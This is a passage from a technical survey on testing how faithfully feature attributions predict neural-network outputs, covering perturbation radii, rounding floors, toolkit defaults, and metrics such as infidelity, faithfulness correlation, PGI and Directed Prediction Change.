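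The number of linear regions does not change so simply during training. Zhu and colleagues found that an upper bound on the number fell over the first few passes through the data and then rose. Humayun and colleagues discovered a further drop near the data very late in training, which Patel and Montúfar (2025) reproduced and discuss in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*. The training data also affect the number of regions. In *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, Qi and Wei (2023) trained a small network on randomly labelled points in a square. The number of regions rose from 1,151 to 4,212 with 500 points, but fell from 1,152 to 35 with 10,000 points, which were too many for the network to fit.

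Networks can be trained directly to have larger linear regions. Lee and colleagues added a penalty that pushes region boundaries away from the data, which raised the median distance from a digit image to the nearest boundary from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy. The benefit was much smaller for an 18-layer network trained on photographs. Calculating the distance for that network required too much computation, so they measured how much the gradient changed at nearby inputs instead. The median change fell by 6 percent.

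Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors, has a less clear effect. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) found that a network's loss became more linear around the data when training used more optimisation steps to produce each altered input. Yet Szymkowiak and colleagues found that when they limited the Euclidean length of the alterations, ResNet-50's departure scale stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 gray levels, about the same as without adversarial training. When the limit applied to each pixel value separately, the departure scale rose from 0.23 to between 0.38 and 0.46 for limits of one to four gray levels, but fell to 0.09 for a limit of eight.

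Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of measure. The 2019 paper measures the absolute gap between the actual loss and its linear prediction, which shrinks if the whole function becomes flatter. The departure scale compares the actual movement with the predicted one. When Szymkowiak and colleagues increased the permitted Euclidean length from its smallest value to its largest, the average squared movement predicted for random directions fell by a factor of about 1,700, but the prediction became no more accurate relative to the size of the movement. On an adversarially trained network, almost any attribution can therefore have low infidelity, including one that scores every feature zero.

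### The rounding-error floor

The gradient is most accurate close to x, but the limited precision of computer arithmetic prevents testing at an extremely small radius. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits. Neighbouring numbers are 0.00000012 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.00000095 apart between 8 and 16. An output within one of these ranges can only change by whole multiples of the spacing there.

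If only x₁ increases from (1, 1), the function x₁x₂ changes by exactly the size of the step, as its gradient predicts. Adding 10 to the function doesn't alter this change, but at fixed numerical precision it leaves fewer digits to record the change.

| Step in x₁, and true change | 32-bit change in x₁x₂ | 32-bit change in x₁x₂ + 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.0002 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0014 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.0014 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.954 × 10⁻⁵ |
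| 10⁻⁶ | 0.954 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.954 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.192 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 |

At a step of 10⁻⁷, the computed change in x₁x₂ is 19 percent too large, and when 10 is added to the product, the computed change is zero. A perfect attribution would look wrong in both cases. The rounding error is usually larger in deep networks because they round at every layer.

As the radius r shrinks, the true change shrinks with it but the rounding error stays roughly the same size, so the ratio of squared error to squared change grows as 1/r². Szymkowiak and colleagues fitted a term of this form to their smallest perturbations and discarded any size at which the term made up 5 percent or more of the measured value. In random directions, this removed only 0.056 percent of their measurements, all at 0.037 gray levels or below. For most of their images, 32-bit arithmetic leaves a usable range between the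 rounding floor and the departure scale, though the range is narrow for a network like CLIP.

Switching to 64-bit arithmetic lowers the floor, since numbers near 11 are then about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart. The 16-bit formats often used to speed up networks raise it. Near 11, neighbouring numbers are 0.0078 apart in one common 16-bit format and 0.0625 apart in another, so a tester should switch these formats off. The normalised error on the gradient's own fidelity curve should keep falling as the radius shrinks. If it rises again at the smallest radii, the likely cause is rounding.

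## Choosing the perturbations and the radii

Above the rounding floor, the result of a local test depends on which perturbations the tester draws. They come from a neighbourhood distribution, which has a shape, a unit of measurement and a size. Two tests can both measure infidelity but use distributions that differ in all three. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) points out that any choice of distribution biases the evaluation.

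### The shape of the perturbations

Noise is the usual choice for small radii. Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to each feature. Uniform noise adds a number between −r and r to each feature, so the perturbed inputs fill a box called the ℓ∞ ball. The ℓ₂ ball contains every input within Euclidean distance r of x. To get a perturbation of length exactly r in a random direction, the tester draws Gaussian noise, divides it by its length and multiplies it by r.

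Changing one feature at a time tests each attribution score separately but misses interactions. For the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the gradient would pass this test perfectly at every radius, but it predicts only half of the actual change for the perturbation (−1, 0.5).

Masking sets a group of features to a baseline value, such as black, and leaves the rest unchanged. Yeh and colleagues argue that masking scattered pixels is nearly meaningless in a photograph, since the neighbouring pixels still reveal what was there. They mask squares instead, with sides of 1 to 10 pixels on handwritten digits and 10 to 30 pixels on ImageNet photographs.

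The replacement value matters more as the masked area grows. Gevaert and colleagues tried replacing pixels with the dataset's average colour, a blurred copy of the image and random noise. One of their tests masks the highest-scoring pixels first and stops when 15 percent of the image is masked. In that test, the results with average colour and with noise had a rank correlation of 0.85. The correlation was only 0.54 in another test, which starts from a fully masked image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first.

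A perturbation can also move the whole input along the straight line to the baseline, with the fraction of the distance covered as the radius. Yeh and colleagues' "noisy baseline" perturbation belongs at the far end of this line, though its name suggests local noise. It is the input minus a noisy copy of the baseline, so subtracting it from the input leaves only the noisy baseline. If the baseline is black, the network receives static with no trace of the original picture. On digits, the gradient had an infidelity of 4.12 in this test and Integrated Gradients 2.75. Both figures are for a jump all the way to the baseline, so the gradient's higher infidelity doesn't show that it predicts the effects of small changes poorly.

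### Distance in high dimension

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528 features. In a space with that many dimensions, nearly all samples of Gaussian noise around x land at about the same distance from it. The squared length of the noise is a sum of d terms that each average σ², so its length is close to σ√d. Here √d is about 388, so noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 38.8. The standard deviation of that length is only about σ/√2, or 0.07, so practically every sample is between 38.5 and 39.1 away from x, even though the most likely change to any single feature is zero.

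Sampling uniformly from an ℓ₂ ball doesn't cover a range of distances when the input has many dimensions. Volume grows as r^d, so for d = 150,528 the share of the ball within 99.9 percent of its radius is 0.999^150,528, or roughly 10⁻⁶⁵, and almost all the draws land very near the surface. Gaussian noise also concentrates around one length, so each value of σ tests essentially one distance, and a fidelity curve needs a separate set of draws for each radius. With ten tabular features the concentration is much weaker. Gaussian noise has an average length of 3.1σ with a standard deviation of 0.7σ, so it is worth rescaling each draw to a fixed length.

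The table gives the size of several perturbations of a plain mid-grey image, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Perturbation | Euclidean length | Largest change to one value |
|---|---|---|
| One 4 × 4 square set to black | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Uniform noise, r = 0.02 | 4.5 | 0.02 |
| 224 scattered pixels set to black | 13 | 0.5 |
| Uniform noise, r = 0.1 | 22 | 0.1 |
| One 30 × 30 square set to black | 26 | 0.5 |
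| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 39 | about 0.46 |
| Whole image set to black | 194 | 0.5 |

Uniform noise of 0.02 is barely visible, but it has a greater vector length than the perturbation that blacks out a 4 × 4 square. Perturbations of different shapes aren't comparable just because they have the same length, so each shape needs its own fidelity curve.

### Random and worst-case directions

Suppose the output is a linear function with slopes w. Among all perturbations of length r, the one that points along w changes the output most, by r‖w‖. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction typically changes it by r‖w‖/√d, which is 388 times smaller for the photograph.

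The gap between worst-case and random perturbations can be wider when the radius limits each feature separately. The worst-case perturbation then moves every feature by r in the direction that raises the output. If all 150,528 slopes are 0.01 or −0.01 and r is 0.01, this perturbation changes the output by 15. Uniform noise with the same r typically changes it by 0.02.

Random directions are still adequate for checking the slopes. If the network is linear over the whole radius, the infidelity under Gaussian noise is σ²‖φ − w‖², which weights errors in every feature's slope equally. The mean squared actual change is σ²‖w‖², so the factor of 388 cancels out of the normalised error.

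Random directions can miss curvature. If the function bends along only one direction, the second-order change in a random direction averages 1/d of its worst-case value, or one part in 150,528. Random directions can also miss a kink. Suppose the earlier function 4·max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + x₂ had 150,526 more features that have no effect. From x₁ = 1, lowering x₁ by 0.5 reaches the kink, but a random perturbation of length 0.5 moves x₁ by only about 0.0013. A typical random perturbation would need a length of 194 to move x₁ by 0.5. A fidelity curve based on noise would therefore show the gradient as almost perfect at lengths where it already fails for a step in a well-chosen direction. ODIN's steps along gradient signs exposed the same kind of failure in trained networks.

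To look for these failures, the tester can search within the radius for the perturbation with the largest gap between predicted and actual change. Projected gradient methods do this by repeatedly taking a small step that widens the gap and moving the result back within the radius if it falls outside. Captum includes such a search for attacking classifiers, with a user-set radius, norm, step size and number of steps. It uses a classification loss, so a tester would have to adapt it to use the attribution's error instead. The search can get stuck at a local maximum, so the true worst case may be worse than the one it finds.

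Average error under noise and worst-case error are best plotted as separate curves, since a worst-case search may find inputs that never occur in use. Coarser noise is a reasonable compromise between the two. If the tester shifts each 16 × 16 pixel block of each colour channel by a single random amount, there are only 588 independent directions, and √588 is about 24. Random draws then come much closer to the worst case among these block perturbations.

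### Subset size as a radius

When the tester masks features, the number of masked features plays the part of the radius. Ancona and colleagues use it in a property called Sensitivity-n. An attribution has this property if, for every set S of n features, the contributions of the features in S add up to the fall in output when all of them move to the baseline:

Σ cᵢ (over i in S) = f(x) − f(x with S at the baseline)

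Completeness is the case n = d. Occlusion satisfies the case n = 1 because it calculates each score by masking one feature. The function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), shows how the two cases conflict. Masking either feature, or both, lowers the output from 1 to 0. Occlusion gives each feature a score of 1, which is right for single features but predicts a fall of 2 for the pair. Integrated Gradients gives each a score of ½, which is right for the pair but predicts only half the fall for a single feature.

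Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared, including these two, can satisfy the equation for every n unless the network behaves linearly. The case n = 1 fixes every score, and those scores give the right totals for pairs only if the features don't interact.

Ancona and colleagues then measured how closely the equation holds at each size. For each input, they drew 100 random sets at each of several sizes, from one feature to about 80 percent of all features, and calculated the correlation between the summed contributions and the falls in output. They averaged the results over a thousand inputs per dataset, using networks for digits, photographs and film reviews. In every experiment, occlusion's correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. It stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets on simple networks, but the researchers recommend methods such as Integrated Gradients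 and DeepLIFT for capturing the combined effect of many features. On a very shallow network for film reviews, all the methods had almost perfect correlations at nearly every size, because each word contributed to the output regardless of its context.

The distance the input moves isn't proportional to the number of values masked. For example, blacking out n values in a mid-grey image gives a perturbation of length 0.5√n, so masking a hundred times as many values moves the input only ten times as far.

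The tester also has to choose the set sizes deliberately. Masking each of 150,528 features with probability ½ covers only a narrow range of sizes, because it masks about 75,264 features every time, with a standard deviation of 194. Yeh and colleagues give the distribution for which SHAP scores have the lowest possible infidelity, so a benchmark that uses it favours SHAP by design. With the same number of features, that distribution masks exactly one feature in about 4 percent of draws and fewer than 388 in about a quarter.

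Masking random sets of pixels gives unstable results on large photographs. Gevaert and colleagues scored the same 256 images 100 times each, and the scores were much steadier when they masked random sets of segments (patches that an algorithm cuts out of the image) instead of pixels. They attribute the instability to the number of possible pixel sets, which grows exponentially with image size. That can't be the whole explanation, because the precision of a correlation depends on how many sets the tester draws, not how many exist. A likelier cause is that large random sets of pixels are all spread evenly over the picture, so neither the summed attributions nor the network's outputs differ much from one set to the next.

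### Units and clipping

Raw units rarely work for tabular data. Noise with σ = 0.1 changes an income by ten cents but a debt-to-income ratio by ten percentage points. Standardising divides each feature by its standard deviation in the training data. If that is $20,000 for income and 12 years for age, σ = 0.1 means $2,000 or 1.2 years. Setting the radius as a share of each feature's range is easier to explain but sensitive to outliers. For example, a single income of $10 million makes 1 percent of the range about $100,000. Measuring the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles avoids this problem.

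If the radius is measured in standard deviations, the tester must rescale the attribution to match. For a feature with a standard deviation of $20,000, this means multiplying the slope per dollar by 20,000. Yes-or-no features can't change by a fraction, so the tester must either switch them with some probability or hold them fixed. Words can't change by a fraction either, so the natural radius for a text is the number of words removed, unless the tester adds noise to the word embeddings.

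Some image networks take pixel values from 0 to 255, some from 0 to 1, and some take values standardised by colour channel. For many ImageNet networks, standardising includes dividing values on the 0–1 scale by about 0.225. Noise with σ = 0.003 is therefore 0.17 grey levels if the network takes standardised values and 0.77 if it takes values from 0 to 1. ResNet-50's embedding had a 10 percent departure scale of 0.15 grey levels, so the smaller figure is near the limit of the linear approximation and the larger is about five times that limit. The scale also determines what colour a baseline of zero represents. It is black on the 0–1 scale, grey on the −1 to 1 scale that Satkiewicz and colleagues use, and the dataset's average colour after standardisation.

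Noise can also push pixels outside their valid range, and clipping them back changes the noise distribution. On a black pixel, clipping sets every negative draw to zero. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 then averages 0.04 instead of zero, which brightens the whole background of a digit image.

The predicted change has to use the clipped perturbation. Suppose a black pixel has a slope of 2 and the draw is −0.1. Clipping keeps the pixel black, so the output doesn't change, but multiplying the slope by the original draw predicts −0.2, an error the attribution didn't cause. The wrapper function described in Captum's *Metrics* prevents this by calculating the perturbation from the original and altered inputs. The example code on the same page returns the noise and the altered input separately, so anyone who adds clipping to it must also recalculate the noise.

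### Toolkit defaults

Captum and Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations, have very different default settings.

| Test | Default perturbation | Draws per input |
|---|---|---|
| Captum, infidelity | None; the example uses Gaussian noise, σ = 0.003 | 10 |
| Quantus, infidelity | 4 × 4 squares set to black | 10 |
| Quantus, faithfulness correlation | 224 random features set to black | 100 |
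| Captum, maximum sensitivity | Uniform noise, r = 0.02 | 10 |
| Quantus, maximum sensitivity | Noise with a bound of 0.2 | 200 |

The two infidelity tests use perturbations of very different sizes. In Captum's example, which uses 32 × 32 colour images, the noise has a length of about 0.17. Blacking out a 4 × 4 square of a mid-grey image gives a perturbation about twenty times longer. Infidelity values from the two libraries are therefore not comparable, even for the same network and attribution.

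By default, Quantus masks 224 features when it computes faithfulness correlation, whatever the size of the input. If each pixel counts as one feature, that is 29 percent of a 28 × 28 digit but 0.4 percent of a 224 × 224 photograph. When a method scores well on digits and badly on photographs with this setting, the change in radius may be the only reason.

Maximum sensitivity measures how much the attribution changes when the input changes, so its settings can't guide the choice of radii for testing the output. The perturbation bound used for maximum sensitivity also varies tenfold. Quantus defaults to 0.2, its *Tutorial Getting Started* uses 0.1, and Satkiewicz and colleagues lowered the bound to 0.02 to get a meaningful test of small perturbations. Quantus' *Getting Started* guide warns that evaluation metrics are often quite sensitive to their settings. For faithfulness correlation, Quantus'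 *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis* lists the baseline value, the subset size and the number of runs as likely sources of this sensitivity.

### The radius grid and its landmarks

Radii should grow by a constant factor because the relevant distances span several orders of magnitude. For a photograph, twelve radii, each double the previous one, from 0.05 to 102.4 gray levels (root-mean-square change per value) cover most of the useful range. Steps of ten gray levels would miss the whole region in which the gradient goes from accurate to useless.

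The grid starts just above the rounding floor. The tester can find this floor by running the same small perturbations in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and noting where the results begin to differ. For a ReLU network, the next reference point is the distance to the nearest linear-region boundary. Below that distance the gradient must be exact apart from rounding, so any larger error points to a bug in the test. The boundary is often too close to be useful for anything else. On digit images, for example, the median distance is 0.0006. In a random direction, the same boundary is typically about √d times farther away, although the perturbation may cross others first.

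Beyond the smallest perturbation that changes the class, the attribution may be explaining a class that the network no longer chooses. Dividing the gap between the top two logits by the length of that gap's gradient gives a rough estimate of this perturbation's length. A gap of 5 and a gradient of length 10 give a distance of 0.5, which is 0.33 gray levels for the photograph. If the network were linear, a random perturbation would typically have to be 388 times longer to close the same gap, and at 128 gray levels it would obscure the picture. Real networks are not linear, so the tester should confirm the estimate with a search such as DeepFool. The distance to any label change that the search finds is an upper limit on the smallest distance.

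The distance to the nearest training example shows how much real cases differ, provided the tester measures it in the same norm and units as the perturbations. It is most useful for tabular data. If the most similar applicant in a credit dataset is 0.8 away in standardised units, a perturbation of length 0.8 is about as large as the difference between two real people. For photographs, the distance is a poor guide to realism. Two unrelated photographs whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 are about 137 apart. An image with added Gaussian noise of length 39 is therefore closer to the original than most other photographs are, even though the noise makes it look unlike any of them.

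The natural upper end of the grid is the distance from the input to the baseline, since methods such as Integrated Gradients divide the change in output between those two points among the features. This distance is 194 for a mid-grey image and a black baseline. Random noise of that length moves the input to a different point from the baseline, so the tester needs a separate curve for steps along the line from the input to the baseline.

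All these landmarks except the rounding floor can vary greatly between inputs. If one photograph changes class at 0.2 gray levels and another at 2, an average error at 1 gray level combines an input well past its class change with one well short of it. A second curve, with each radius expressed as a multiple of the input's own class-changing distance, separates the two cases.

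## Scoring the match between predicted and actual change

For each radius, the tester now has a predicted change p and an actual change a for every perturbation. A score condenses these pairs into one number. Scores differ in which faults they reflect, and some grow with the radius no matter how good the attribution is.

### Infidelity and normalised error

Infidelity is the mean squared gap between prediction and outcome, and normalised error divides it by the mean squared actual change:

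infidelity = mean((p − a)²)

normalised error = mean((p − a)²) / mean(a²)

A normalised error of 0 means perfect prediction. An attribution that scores every feature zero gets exactly 1, so anything above 1 is worse than predicting no change.

Suppose a tester perturbs the inputs of the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1) by adding independent Gaussian noise, δ₁ and δ₂, with standard deviation σ. The gradient, (1, 1), predicts a change of δ₁ + δ₂. This differs from the actual change by δ₁δ₂, so the gradient's infidelity is σ⁴. The attribution (1.5, 1.5) makes both slopes 50 percent too steep, which raises the infidelity to 0.5σ² + σ⁴. The mean squared actual change is 2σ² + σ⁴.

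| σ | Infidelity of (1, 1) | Infidelity of (1.5, 1.5) | Normalised error of (1, 1) | Normalised error of (1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00000001 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0051 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The steep attribution at σ = 0.01 has half the infidelity of the correct gradient at σ = 0.1. Raw infidelity therefore can't be compared across radii.

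The same pattern holds in general. If an attribution has the wrong slopes, its error grows in proportion to the radius r, so its infidelity grows like r². The squared actual change also grows like r², so the normalised error, which is the ratio of the two, stays constant. For the gradient of a smooth network, the error comes only from curvature. Yeh and colleagues bound the gradient's infidelity by a constant times the fourth power of the perturbation's length, and dividing by r² leaves a normalised error that shrinks like r² as r approaches 0. The normalised error does not shrink where the gradient is zero, such as at a local maximum, because the gradient then predicts no change and the normalised error is 1 at every radius.

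On a fidelity curve, a flat stretch of normalised error at small radii is a sign that the attribution's slopes are wrong. With Gaussian noise, the height of this stretch is ‖φ − w‖²/‖w‖², where φ is the attribution vector and w is the true gradient.

Papers that report infidelity rarely also report the mean squared change. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, uses Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02, while *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) uses σ = 0.2. On the same network and pixel scale, the same error in the slopes would give an infidelity 100 times higher at σ = 0.2.

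Comparisons between datasets have the same problem. When Yeh and colleagues masked squares, the gradient's infidelity was 2.38 on handwritten digits, 15.99 on small colour photographs and 0.25 on ImageNet. The squares and the networks' output scales differed, so these figures don't show that the gradient works best on ImageNet. Yeh and colleagues also fitted the scale factor β, which keeps any method's infidelity at or below the mean squared change. One method scored 16.03 on the small photographs, so the mean squared change there was at least 16.03, and SHAP's infidelity of 5.78 is a normalised error of at most 0.36. It is impossible to tell whether the gradient did any better than predicting no change.

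### Averages that hide failure close to the input

When squared error is averaged over several radii, the largest perturbations dominate the mean. If the predicted slope is wrong, a step of 1 contributes 10,000 times as much squared error as a step of 0.01.

The function with the kink, 4·max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + x₂, shows how misleading a pooled score can be. Suppose a tester starts at (1, 1) and lowers x₁ by a random amount between 0 and 1. The gradient is exact for half of these steps and more accurate than Integrated Gradients for two thirds of them. But the gradient greatly overestimates the change on the longest steps, so its infidelity over all steps is 0.67, compared with 0.33 for Integrated Gradients. Someone who saw only the pooled scores would choose Integrated Gradients, even though it predicts only half the actual change for every step up to 0.5.

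If the tester divides the total squared error over all inputs by the total squared change, the inputs with the largest changes dominate the score. If the tester instead averages the per-input ratios, one input where the output barely changes can dominate the average. The median of these ratios is less vulnerable to both problems.

### Correlation, rank and sign

The Pearson correlation between p and a measures how closely the pairs follow a rising straight line. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) uses it in a score now known as faithfulness correlation. Ancona and colleagues used the same calculation, with random, equal-sized groups of masked features, to measure Sensitivity-n.

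For a linear network under Gaussian noise, the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the attribution and the true slopes. None of the scores depends on the radius in this case, and the table shows how they respond to particular faults.

| Attribution | Normalised error | Normalised error after fitting β | Pearson correlation | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct slopes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
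| Every score doubled | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Every sign reversed | 4 | 0 | −1 | 0% |
| Right length, 60° off | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Right length, 90° off | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| All zeros | 1 | 1 | Undefined | Undefined |

Correlation does not detect a wrong scale. In the earlier example, (1, 1) and (1.5, 1.5) have the same correlation at every σ, above 0.9999 at σ = 0.01 and 0.82 at σ = 1. Unlike a fitted β, correlation detects reversed signs. Satkiewicz and colleagues rescale their attributions before computing infidelity so that infidelity reflects direction and not an arbitrary scale.

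A constant error also does not change the correlation. For example, if x₁² + x₂² is perturbed from (1, 1) by a vector δ of length r in a random direction, the actual change is 2δ₁ + 2δ₂ + r². The gradient predicts 2δ₁ + 2δ₂ and misses r², which is the same for every draw. The correlation is therefore exactly 1 at every radius, but the normalised error at r = 2 is 0.5.

Correlation requires variation among the perturbations. It is undefined if the tester masks all the features or moves the input a fixed distance along the line to the baseline, because each gives only one perturbation. It is also noisy in small samples, so with 100 draws, an attribution unrelated to the network will typically score between −0.2 and 0.2.

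Rank correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of p and a, so it measures only how consistently larger predictions go with larger changes. Its main advantage is that saturation does not affect it. If the other logits stay fixed, a class's probability depends only on its own logit, and the rank correlation is the same for the logit and the probability.

Sign agreement is the share of perturbations for which p and a have the same sign. It suits a user who wants to know only whether raising a feature helps or hurts. But it can be high even when the predicted sizes are badly off, as with ODIN's steps, where the gradient almost always predicted the right sign but usually overestimated the change. It also gives a change of 0.0001 the same weight as a change of 10, so rounding errors can distort it at tiny radii.

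For a smooth network with a nonzero gradient, the correlation and sign agreement between the gradient's predicted changes and the actual changes both approach their maximum as the radius r shrinks. The correlation's distance from its maximum shrinks in proportion to r², but the share of wrong signs shrinks only in proportion to r, because the predicted change is always close to zero in some directions.

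### Worst-case error

The worst-case error is the largest value of |p − a| over all perturbations within the radius. A wrong slope gives a worst-case error of r‖φ − w‖, and for the gradient of a smooth network the error is at most ½Mr², the bound given earlier. Dividing the worst-case error by the largest actual change within the same radius makes it comparable across radii.

This score can't fall as the radius grows, because a larger ball contains every perturbation in the smaller one. A failure close to x therefore stays visible in the unnormalised curve. A maximum estimated by random sampling depends on the number of draws, and will usually be lower over 10 draws than over 1,000.

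### Prediction gaps

*OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, includes two scores that use only the ranking of the features. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds a little Gaussian noise to the k highest-ranked features and measures the average absolute change in the predicted probability:

PGI = mean |f(x + δ) − f(x)|, with noise only on the top k features

The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same quantity, but with noise added only to the other features. A good ranking has a high PGI and a low PGU. *OpenXAI* summarises each gap by the area under its curve as k varies.

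The calculation ignores the sizes of the attribution scores. With two features, the attributions (4, 1), (400, 1) and (4, 3.9) all get the same PGI, although they predict very different changes in the output. Close to x, both gaps also grow in proportion to the noise, so a higher PGI may only reflect more noise.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) shows how the gap depends on radius, using a model that outputs 1 if the first feature is positive and 0 otherwise. At the point (2, 2) with k = 1, an explanation that ranks the second feature first has a gap of zero, because that feature has no effect. The correct explanation's gap is the probability that noise pushes the first feature below zero. With Gaussian noise, that probability is about 0.00003 at σ = 0.5, 0.02 at σ = 1 and 0.16 at σ = 2. The paper argues that nobody can choose the right amount of noise without already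 knowing which explanation to expect.

That objection is fair to PGI as a general test of importance but weaker against it as a local test, because the output is constant near (2, 2) and neither feature matters there. Reporting the gap at several noise levels would show at which level the first feature begins to matter.

### Directed Prediction Change

Random sampling makes infidelity noisy. On a network for skin-lesion images, Iselborn and colleagues found that they needed many perturbations to keep the uncertainty ranges of different methods from overlapping heavily. They proposed Directed Prediction Change (DPC), which replaces the random perturbations with a fixed sequence.

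DPC is based on an older procedure that sets features to their average values in order of importance and records the change in output at each step. The older procedure counts it as a mistake when replacing an important feature raises the output, even if the slope predicts that rise. This happens, for example, when a feature has a positive slope and lies below its average, because replacing it increases its value. On linear models, the older procedure rated the gradient barely better than random scores, even though the gradient describes a linear model's behaviour exactly.

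DPC corrects this by multiplying the change in output at each step by two signs:

sign(φᵢ) · sign(δᵢ) · (change in output)

The tester runs the sequence once from the most important feature and once from the least important, then takes the area between the two curves, giving extra weight to the early steps. A larger area is better. The magnitudes of the scores affect only the order of the features, so DPC resembles a sign test weighted by the size of the actual change.

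Iselborn and colleagues tried 4,744 combinations of method and settings on a credit dataset with 20 features and on the skin images, using a linear model and a neural network for each dataset. On the linear models, the gradient now scored well above the other methods on DPC. DeepLiftSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, often scored below random attributions on the linear credit model. This is probably because of its units, since DeepLiftSHAP gives contributions rather than slopes, and converting them to slopes would recover the gradient of a linear model.

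DPC needed 40 runs of the image network per explanation, against 640 for infidelity. The mean running time fell from 4,925 seconds to 594, an 8.3-fold speedup, and the median speedup was 9.9-fold. This advantage shrinks as more attributions are scored per image. Infidelity's perturbations don't depend on the attribution, so a tester can run the network on them once and reuse the outputs for every method. DPC's sequence depends on each attribution's ranking and needs new runs. With more than 16 attributions per image, infidelity needs fewer runs in total. Scoring every method on the same perturbations also removes much of the noise from the comparison.

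The next table gives the rank correlations between the two scores. Negative values mean agreement, because low infidelity and high DPC are both good.

| Model | All methods except LIME | LIME settings only |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, linear | −0.71 | −0.83 |
| Credit, neural network | −0.42 | +0.70 |
| Skin images, linear | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| Skin images, neural network | −0.42 | −0.64 |

Iselborn and colleagues conclude that DPC measures the same property as local infidelity, and they attribute the exceptions to outliers and to the narrow spread of infidelity values. But the two measures agree only moderately, which is not enough to support that conclusion, and they use different radii. The infidelity test used noise with σ = 0.2 in standardised units, while DPC moves each feature to its average, about 0.8 units for a typical normally distributed feature, and keeps it there for the rest of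 the sequence. The attributions also explained logits while the tests measured probabilities, which should affect infidelity more than a score based on signs and ranks.

A simpler reading of the narrow spread, at least for the image network, is that all the LIME settings predicted the actual change poorly. Their infidelities ranged from roughly 0.000639 to 0.000641. The worst settings had scores near zero, so their infidelity was almost equal to the mean squared actual change. Even the best setting was therefore less than 1 percent better than predicting no change. A normalised error would have made this clear.

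DPC is also less reliable on images, as its designers acknowledge. When a step changes a whole patch, DPC sums the scores and the movements separately before taking their signs. Suppose two pixels have slopes of 3 and −2 as their scores and move by 0.1 and −0.3. The predicted change is 0.9, but the scores sum to 1 and the movements to −0.2, so DPC treats the prediction as a decrease. Taking the sign of φᵀδ for the whole patch would avoid this error.

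### Three choices behind every score

Shanklin and colleagues organise these measures of faithfulness by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with x, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the responses into one number. They reconstruct eight published measures in this form, and each reconstruction ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

| Measure | Change to the input | Good response |
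|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbation | Output changes by the predicted amount |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups set to a baseline | Larger summed scores go with larger falls |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features deleted | Output falls |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Growing sets of top-ranked regions replaced | Output falls quickly |
| PGI | Noise on top-ranked features | Output changes a lot |
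| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | Output stays high |
| Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image | Output recovers quickly |
| PGU | Noise on the other features | Output barely changes |

Faithfulness correlation combines its results by computing a correlation, while the other seven metrics average theirs. Only infidelity and faithfulness correlation compare the sizes of the attribution scores with the model's response. The rest use the scores only to select or rank features.

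To prove that such measures can conflict, Shanklin and colleagues construct a function of four on/off features whose output is 20 when all are on. Switching off a single feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Infidelity tests an attribution against these single-feature changes. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test the attribution's two highest-ranked features. Sufficiency is the fall in output when only those two stay on, and comprehensiveness is the fall when only those two are switched off.

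| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution perfectly predicts the effect of switching any single feature, but it ranks last on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Its top two features alone produce an output of only 1, because the first feature has a large effect only in combination with others. The second attribution scores better than the third on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. The radius in this example also differs between measures, since infidelity changes one feature at a time and the other measures change two.

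Shanklin and colleagues argue that these conflicts come from different claims about what an explanation means, and that more precise measurement won't resolve them. Gevaert and colleagues found low correlations between most measures across 14 attribution methods and several image datasets, which is consistent with this argument. Noise can also produce low correlations, but the four-feature example contains no noise.

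The framework can also identify a test that is implicit in an explanation procedure. The US bank's method for explaining credit refusals divides the difference between an applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among groups of related features, then names the largest contributors. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation in which perturbations replace the applicant's values with those of the reference profile. A notice that scores well may therefore provide little information about how a small rise in income would affect the decision.

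### Max-sensitivity

Benchmarks often report max-sensitivity beside infidelity, although it tests the attribution's stability and not its predictions. Yeh and colleagues define it as

max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y within distance r of x

where φ(y) is the attribution recomputed at y. The network's output doesn't appear in the formula. A method that returns the same scores for every input gets a perfect 0, as Yeh and colleagues point out. Like any maximum over a ball, it can't fall as r grows, and for the gradient of a smooth network it grows at most in proportion to r.

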